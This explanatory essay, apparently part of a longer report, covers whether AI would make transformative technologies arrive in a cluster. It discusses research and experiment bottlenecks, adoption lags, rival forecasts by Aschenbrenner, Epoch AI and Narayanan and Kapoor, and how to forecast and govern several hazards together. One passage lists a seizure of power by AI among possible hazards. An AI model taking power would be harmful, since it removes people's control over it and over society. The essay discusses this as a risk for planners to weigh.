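These figures describe the whole economy, and research could be different. They also hold the set of automated tasks fixed, whereas much of the benefit of automation has come from extending it to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American firms had automated nothing more after 1950, the country would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity. Their measure of automation is rough, since they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. But the result suggests that weak links delay growth more than they prevent it.

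Their simulations suggest the same. If machines keep improving at their historical rate, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines across the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Some of the weak links in research that Jones (2026) describes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* are mental tasks, such as choosing which hypothesis to test, which people still have to do even though computers calculate at great speed. AI can remove this kind of weak link by getting better at choosing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by letting the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrink as AI becomes more capable. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI can multiply research by at most 1 divided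 by that share, so the limit rises from 2 to 10 as the share falls from a half to a tenth.

But the model leaves out the computing power that AI experiments use. More capable AI may quickly remove weak links that depend on judgement, but it won't quickly remove those that depend on waiting, such as waiting for a tumour to grow in a mouse. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with another 2026 model, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about how soon machines can take over the slowest tasks.

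### Experiments in AI research

AI research seems to be the only field where anyone has estimated this elasticity directly. Its experiments are mostly trial training runs, so computing power limits how many can be run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and the companies used much more of it per researcher. The size of this response implies an elasticity of 2.58, which would make thinking and computing good substitutes.

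Another explanation is that the companies needed more computing power because their models were getting bigger. What works in a small model may not work in a large one. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many nearly full-size training runs each company had enough computing power for, rather than the raw computing power itself, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra thinking would be useless without more computing power.

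The data aren't enough to show which estimate is right. They include only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had figures on research computing for only one company in one year, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its main models. The number of full-size experiments therefore never changes in their data, which makes the second estimate particularly doubtful. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, almost the reverse of the proportions Whitfill and Wu assumed.

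If the elasticity is below 1, the software feedback loop can accelerate by itself only if each improvement in algorithms makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution inconclusive and estimate the strength of the loop in another way. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. They estimate that algorithms must become about 15% more efficient to raise the index by one point, which takes about 15% more research effort. Progress would therefore accelerate by itself only if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That would still be too little for progress to accelerate by itself,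 though they stress that the estimate is very rough and that the gain has been rising.

They also expect growth spurts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress looks rapid at first, but even if that process ends up needing no computing, the total only halves. This is the case of an elasticity of 0.5 again. They expect AI to help most where researchers can check results with little computing, as when they make an existing model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take large training runs to test.

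### Ways around slow experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments will slow research, but still think a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not. One reason is that overall progress depends on the average across fields. They argue that even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance enough to compensate.

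This works if we count discoveries, but less well if we count their value. When a field improves very quickly, its products usually get cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them, as American businesses did with computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a footnote that this can happen. In any case, a high average across fields doesn't by itself produce a cluster of dissimilar technologies, since a decade with a century of progress in mathematics and none in medicine would bring no new drugs.

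A better reply is that AI could choose and design experiments much more carefully, spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on planning the most informative tests and analysing the results. In the formula, a more informative experiment counts as several ordinary ones, so this raises *E* as well as *T*. At an elasticity of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in thinking alone doubles research effort. If each experiment also becomes ten times as informative, research effort rises about 20-fold.

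How much faster research could go with better-chosen experiments depends on how many experiments laboratories waste now. Even perfect choices add little where many experiments already succeed, and they don't shorten an experiment that has to run its course, such as a drug trial.

Simulations can replace some experiments, and MacAskill and Moorhouse mention biochemistry, materials science and robotics as promising fields. For example, Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, but only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009, because computers had ruled out most of the bad ones. But the time from first flight to official approval rose from about ten months to twenty. Engineers could simulate the physics they understood well, but they still needed real tests to find what they had missed.

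Biology is harder to simulate because scientists don't know all the relevant rules. They kept determining protein structures by experiment even after AlphaFold's release. Simulation could still transform a field once there is enough data, but somebody has to collect that data first, so experiments matter most in the fields that simulation can't yet handle.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect laboratories to move people from desk work to bench work first and to add robots later. Moving people helps only a little, since chemists already spend much of their time at the bench. Robots could carry out many more experiments. If the number of robots doubled every year or so, as some estimates of an industrial explosion suggest, *E* could eventually grow a thousandfold in a decade.

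More robots let a laboratory run more experiments, but they do much less to shorten each one. A laboratory can test 10,000 catalysts at once, but if it needs the results of one two-year study to design the next, three such studies take six years, however many robots it has. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this problem and argue that a fixed delay of a few years would postpone a century's worth of progress in a decade, not prevent it. That is right for a single delay at the start, but not for fields in which every new advance needs another long test.

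Together, these replies make a very low elasticity unlikely for research as a whole, but they don't support using a single value for every field. Mathematics needs almost no experiments. Chemistry has many short ones that robots can run side by side. Medicine, farming and nuclear power have long ones, which the law often requires.

### From a working technology to a changed economy

Faster research gets a technology working sooner, but people still have to adopt it. More thinking may do even less to remove bottlenecks in adoption than bottlenecks in research. Electric motors worked for decades before factory owners benefited fully from them.

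Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained part of this delay in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a major new technology also has to retrain workers, reorganise its work and develop new products. These investments can cost more than the technology, but national statistics mostly don't count them as investment. Suppose a firm with an output of $100 million moves a tenth of its staff from production to redesigning its work. Its measured output falls to about $90 million, so it looks less productive, although it has built something valuable. Years later, the new system raises output, and because the investment in it wasn't counted, the firm looks more productive than it is.

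Measured productivity therefore dips and then rises, in a J shape. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that American total factor productivity was about 16% higher in 2017 than official figures showed, after counting the unmeasured investments that accompanied computers and software. Slow measured growth in the first years of AI would be weak evidence that AI was useless. But part of the delay is real, because the retraining and redesign take time whether or not statisticians count them.

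Early evidence on AI is consistent with a slow start. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives reported by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three. Many of them were probably judging older and much weaker AI than today's, but that AI could already do a lot and had still changed little in most firms.

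Slow diffusion could explain the lag of 20 to 30 years that Silverberg and Lehnert found between innovation and productivity growth. Silverberg describes research showing that large infrastructure, such as transport and energy systems, often takes around 50 years to spread. Adoption would then be fastest after about 25 years, which is in the middle of the 20 to 30 year range.

The lag should be shorter for AI itself, because a firm can start using a new model the day it is released, without building anything. AI can also help write the software and training material that firms need to adopt other technologies. But it would do much less to shorten the delay from replacing buildings, vehicles and power stations that still work. A new kind of power station could be ready decades early and still spread slowly, unless it was so much cheaper that owners scrapped their old ones.

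### How unequal bottlenecks spread a cluster out

Suppose that three technologies are each 20 years away at today's pace, so that without AI they would arrive together. AI then raises thinking a thousandfold in all three fields, but the elasticity is 1 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0.5 in the third. After allowing for duplicated work, with *λ* at 0.75, progress becomes about 13 times as fast in the first field, five times in the second and 1.7 times in the third. The table shows how long each technology would take to arrive, ignoring any further fishing out:

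| Elasticity in the field | Only thinking rises | Experiments also rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 years | 8 months |
| 0.8 | 4 years | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 12 years | 2 years |

AI brings all three technologies forward, but they arrive over more than a decade instead of together. More thinking would widen the gap, because it would keep speeding up the first field after the third could go no faster. If experiments also become ten times as plentiful or informative, all three arrive within about a year and a half of each other. More plentiful or informative experiments therefore do much more than smarter AI to make dissimilar technologies arrive close together.

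Unequal bottlenecks can also create a cluster that would not otherwise exist. Suppose that one technology needs 27 years of thinking and 3 years of tests, and another needs 7 years of thinking and 5 of tests. Without AI, they would arrive 18 years apart. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, both arrive after 5.7 years. AI thus tends to bunch technologies whose remaining tests take about equally long, even if they would otherwise have arrived far apart.

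## Which technologies would come with AI, in what order and how soon

Forecasters mostly imagine one of three sequences, depending on what they think limits progress. If the main limit is research, AI that automates AI research should soon speed up everything else. If the limit is the supply of labour and machinery, AI would transform ordinary work before it transformed science. If the limit is how quickly people change the way they work, even very capable AI would take decades to have its full effect.

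| Sequence | What would arrive with AI | Timing its supporters give |
|---|---|---|
| Research first | Robots, then new science and industry | Superintelligence around 2028, robots at most a few years later |
| Broad automation first | Robots, factories and automated science at about the same time | Full automation around 2040 |
| Adoption sets the pace | Different uses in different industries | Decades |

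Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any person at nearly all thinking work.

### Research first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the best-known version of this sequence in 2024. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues that AI could match the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027. A company could then run the equivalent of 100 million researchers and make a decade's progress in algorithms within a year. He expects these AI researchers to solve robotics next, since he thinks robots mainly lack good software, though this might add "a few years of delay". After that, he expects a century's worth of research in other fields to take only years, and the economy to grow by 30% a year or more. Axios notes in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that he has money at stake because he invests in AI.

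He also gives a slower version with checkable milestones. In it, AI speeds up AI researchers' work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, more than triples the pace of progress in 2027–28 and multiplies it at least tenfold in 2028–29. So far this looks about right. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved as much in a year as they previously would have in two. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code. That would mean AI alone raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times what it had been. But METR stressed that this was very uncertain, and Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence.

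The most serious objection is that AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and hiring more researchers doesn't provide it. Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury notes that universities employ tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers, yet about a thousand people at AI companies produce most of the progress in leading models, apparently because the academics lack the computing power to contribute more. Aschenbrenner replies that many academics worked on the wrong problems and didn't know what the companies knew. He adds that a millionfold increase in thinking only has to make each experiment ten times as useful. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and pointless experiments could save two-thirds to nine-tenths of the computing power used on most projects.

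Those savings are plausible, but researchers can make them only once. After that, progress depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms became about 100 times as efficient in four years while a leading company's research effort grew perhaps tenfold. This implies that efficiency doubled about twice for each doubling of research effort, well above the 1.2 times that Davidson and colleagues cite. But he attributes the whole gain to the researchers, even though companies also had much more computing power for experiments by the end.

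The argument that AI will lead to advances in robotics looks stronger now than it did in 2024, because language models have since overtaken specialised systems on several robot benchmarks. The argument is weaker for the rest of science, and even MacAskill and Moorhouse expect fields with slow experiments to lag far behind.

Some people in this camp now expect automated AI research very soon. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 at the latest (Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027 (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what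 we should do next*). These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not what effects it will have.

A fast cluster also depends on several developments happening in sequence. The philosopher Dan Williams divides the view into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards (Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). If each claim had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be about 34%.

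### Broad automation first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will change the economy mostly by doing ordinary jobs. They point out that American output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private and public research each contributed about 0.2 percentage points, together about a fifth of the growth, while additional machinery and buildings contributed about half. American employers also spend around twenty times as much on other labour as on research labour, so automating other labour should be worth much more.

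Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, describes how such growth could reinforce itself. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI take over more tasks. This automation raises output, and people invest part of the increase in more computing power. In the model, research also speeds up, mostly because a much larger economy can afford more of it.

Erdil and Barnett also think that fully automating research is harder than it looks. They examined 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six required abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks, which included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can do all of these tasks.

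This sequence implies a tighter cluster than Aschenbrenner's, though probably a later one. If AI can't take over most sciences until it can handle equipment, capable robots have to arrive no later than fully automated science. Chips, factories and power stations would also expand together, because each is an input to the others.

The figure of one-fifth understates what research contributes, because firms buy new machinery partly in response to research that has made it worth buying. In a standard growth model where labour earns 60% of income, a 1% rise in productivity raises output per worker by about 1.7% (1/0.6) once firms have invested in response. By that calculation, research still accounts for only about 35% of the growth in output per hour. But these figures come from a period when research effort grew gradually, so they are weak evidence of what a thousandfold increase would do.

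The best objection is that AI research needs no toxic materials or tissue samples, so companies could automate it long before they automate medicine or most ordinary jobs. That seems to be happening, since Anthropic already delegates a good share of its research to AI, while most firms have seen no effect on productivity yet. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive in ordinary office work, but still expects them to transform AI research.

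Erdil and Barnett answer that automating AI research wouldn't be enough by itself, because better algorithms also require experiments. Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the elasticity between thinking and experiments in AI research were the same, progress from software alone would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. But factories are a poor guide to AI companies, and Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that they know of no good estimate for AI research. Later attempts to estimate it have been inconclusive.

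Erdil now expects full automation much sooner than before. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Erdil expected AI to take at least 30 to 35 years to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu still put human-level AI about three decades away. By November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, and Erdil gave a 10–20% chance to a software explosion within three years. The questions differed slightly, but the forecast date seems to have moved about fifteen years earlier in less than two years. Although sceptical about software explosions, Erdil expects robots to improve quickly, and told Patel to expect AI by the end of 2027 that can make robots do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

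### Adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats new AI methods, products based on them and people's adoption of those products as separate processes, each with its own speed limits. They call electricity a normal technology too, so a "normal" technology can still have large effects. If the electrification of American factories is a guide, large productivity gains could come around forty years after the first useful product.

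In this sequence, inventions that arrive together need not change people's lives all at once. Software companies might reorganise around AI within a few years, while hospitals and builders might take decades. Consistent with this, Lambert (2026) wrote in September, in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, that AI was "still a rounding error in everyday life".

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes the comparison with earlier technologies and argues that advanced AI would not be slow to spread. Unlike electric motors, an AI that could do a whole job would not require a new factory, and once it had learned the job, the developer could copy it. New firms could also use AI throughout their operations from the start and take customers from slower rivals.

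Narayanan replies that AI could do every task without doing every job. A 2026 comment by Narayanan on Anthropic's figures predicts that AI will take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people will still do the essential but hard-to-define work in between. This has already happened in programming, where many teams have AI write almost all their code but still need engineers and deliver software only moderately faster. The reply is good as long as AI needs people to connect its tasks, but METR and others have found that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, which leaves fewer gaps for people to fill.

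Slow adoption could also slow AI development. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, raises the possibility that nobody can develop human-level AI in isolation from the real world. If an AI has to learn a job by doing it, developers can't improve it much faster than employers let it practise. Few hospitals would let an AI practise on patients, although Anthropic can let one practise on the company's own research.

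Narayanan (2026) has since attached a condition to the forecast, saying in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is right unless there is some future discontinuity, for example from AI that improves itself. That is a big exception, because Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo predict such a discontinuity. Narayanan still denies that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work.

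In November 2025, the two camps published a joint statement of what they agree on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. A middle ground seems easier to find one field at a time. AI research could follow Aschenbrenner's sequence while hospitals followed Narayanan and Kapoor's, and the technologies would then arrive much further apart than in either forecast alone.

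### Forecasting technologies together

We can't calculate the chance that AI and robots will both arrive by a certain date from separate forecasts for each. Suppose AI that can automate research has a 50% chance of arriving by then. Capable robots have a 60% chance if this AI arrives by that date, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The chance of both is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The overall chance of robots is 35%, so treating the two as independent would give only 0.5 × 0.35, or 17.5%.

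| Outcome by the date | With the link | Treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both arrive | 30% | 17.5% |
| Only the AI arrives | 20% | 32.5% |
| Only the robots arrive | 5% | 17.5% |
| Neither arrives | 45% | 32.5% |

The link between the two technologies makes it more likely that both arrive, and also more likely that neither does. A government that ignored the link would prepare too much for a future in which only one arrives, and too little for the other two outcomes.

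A slow field greatly reduces the chance of a full cluster. Suppose a major new class of medicines has a 30% chance of arriving by the same date if the AI does, whether or not robots arrive too. The chance that all three technologies arrive by that date is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 9%.

All these numbers are illustrative. Evidence on how fast AI is improving AI research, such as METR's estimate, would help set the 50%. The 60% depends on whether robots mainly lack good software or are also short of parts, such as precision gearboxes. The 10% depends on how quickly robots would improve with today's AI. One way to estimate that rate is from their progress before language models began to control them.

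We also can't infer from these probabilities what would happen if a government paused AI research. If AI causes the progress in robots, a successful pause would cut the chance of robots arriving to 10%. If cheap chips cause the progress in both AI and robots, and AI contributes nothing to robots, that chance would stay at 35%. The joint forecast is the same in either case, so policymakers also need evidence about what causes the progress.

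Two technologies that both arrive by 2040 could still arrive ten years apart, so to forecast a cluster we also have to estimate the gap between them. Suppose capable robots have a 2% chance of arriving in any year before AI automates research and a 20% chance in any year afterwards. The chance that they follow within five years is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, compared with about 10% if the yearly chance had stayed at 2%.

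Expert surveys could help estimate how soon other technologies would follow AI, but they usually ask about each technology separately. One exception is a 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and her colleagues, which asked respondents to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically (for example, tenfold) within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty years. These answers fit a gradual spread from field to field better than a sudden cluster, although the respondents were experts on AI, not on medicine or manufacturing.

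Subtracting one survey date from another is an unreliable way to estimate the gap between two technologies. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The forecast for every *occupation* reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a 69-year gap makes little sense. If the wording of a question can shift the date by decades, it could also explain the gap between the dates for AI and robots. It would be better to ask the same experts when robots would arrive if AI automated research in 2028, and again if it did so in 2040.

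### Technology coupling and the order of arrival

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for two technologies whose timing is linked because developing one tends to lead to the other. One technology may be a necessary step towards the other, or the other may be such an obvious application that somebody is bound to build it. His main example is whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular human brain in software. Scientists who learned enough to do this would probably first learn enough to build an AI loosely based on a brain, which Bostrom considers more dangerous. People who promoted brain emulation as a safer route to machine intelligence than designing a mind from scratch might therefore get the dangerous AI instead.

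Coupling complicates another of Bostrom's ideas, differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. This works only if people can advance one without the other. A better AI model of how proteins behave could help people design both vaccines and toxins, so a funder can't pay for one effect alone. The later stages of development may be easier to separate, since a government can build vaccine factories without helping anybody make a virus.

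Bostrom argues that the order in which technologies arrive affects risk, even if all of them eventually arrive. He suggests that it would be better if superintelligence came before advanced nanotechnology, because a well-behaved superintelligence could help people manage nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology a 10% risk, which falls to 2% with a superintelligence's help. The total risk is then 21.6% if superintelligence comes first and 28% if nanotechnology does.

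Bostrom recognises that delaying superintelligence can reverse this result, because people could use the extra time for research that makes AI safer. In the example, it would be better to have nanotechnology first if that research cut the risk from superintelligence from 20% to below about 13%.

Slow adoption can also let misuse of AI arrive before the protection against it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that attackers don't have to go through an organisation's slow process for adopting new tools. A criminal can use a new AI model on the day of its release, while a hospital may need a year to approve the software that would protect it. If so, the adoption-paced sequence is the slowest for most benefits but not for misuse.

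### Several hazards at once

A cluster of dangerous technologies would be harder to govern than the same technologies spread over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of possible hazards includes bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology, and a seizure of power by AI or the people who control it. Suppose a government needs three years to write good rules for a new technology and has enough experts to work on two at a time. If two technologies arrive every three years, each has rules after three years, but if six arrive at once, the last two wait nine years.

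Hazards can also combine. Six technologies form 15 pairs, and an agency that oversees only one might miss the danger in a pair, such as a new pathogen and a drone that can spread it. A crisis in one area would draw money and attention from the others, as COVID-19 did when it disrupted tuberculosis programmes and routine vaccinations.

AI could help clear the backlog. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could provide tools for far better coordination and more competent government. It could draft rules, look for loopholes, predict the effects of a treaty or help inspectors check that countries comply. But it couldn't hold a vote, and officials would have to trust its advice. If AI cut the time needed for each set of rules from three years to two, the last of the six technologies would wait six years instead of nine, which is still twice as long as if the technologies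 had arrived gradually.

If AI makes all these hazards possible, governments could also control them by controlling AI, for example by testing models before release. Kapoor and Narayanan call this approach brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls have worked partly because enriched uranium is hard to make, whereas the basic methods of building AI are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spread defences throughout society, but they accept that early testing could give defenders more time to prepare. Even a few months could be enough to get defences ready before the hazards arrive in the areas that matter most.

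### Earlier forecasts of joint arrival

People have often predicted that several transformative technologies would arrive together. In 2002, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. It described benefits that might come within ten to twenty years.

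The predictions that depended mostly on electronics did best. By 2022, hundreds of millions of people wore devices that tracked their health, and almost anyone with a phone could look up information instantly. The report also predicted that fast connections between brains and machines would transform factory work and driving, but twenty years later only a small number of patients had brain implants that let them control a computer. Control over human genes arrived slightly late and on a small scale, when British and American regulators approved the first medicine based on CRISPR gene editing at the end of 2023.

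In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (mainly AI). He expected AI to reach human level by 2029, which now looks quite possible. He also expected robots small enough to travel through the bloodstream around the same time, but nobody has built anything close to the ones he described. In genetics, the cost of reading DNA fell even faster than the cost of computing, but new treatments still take years to test.

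These forecasters were right that the fields would share tools, but they seem to have assumed too easily that this would make the fields advance together. Chips and software improved about as fast as they had hoped, while technologies that had to work inside a living body or build things atom by atom fell behind. This counts against the idea that cheap computing is enough to produce a cluster. It counts less against Aschenbrenner's sequence, in which the other technologies come after AI that can do the research itself, because no such AI existed in 2002 or 2005.

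Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a newer forecast of this kind in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. He describes a wave of technologies centred on AI and synthetic biology, with robotics, quantum computing and new sources of energy around them. Three years later, AI is clearly ahead of the others, but it is too early to judge the forecast. It would be hard to judge even later, because Suleyman gives few dates and doesn't say how close together the technologies have to arrive. A prediction that capable robots will follow automated AI research within five years would be much easier to test.
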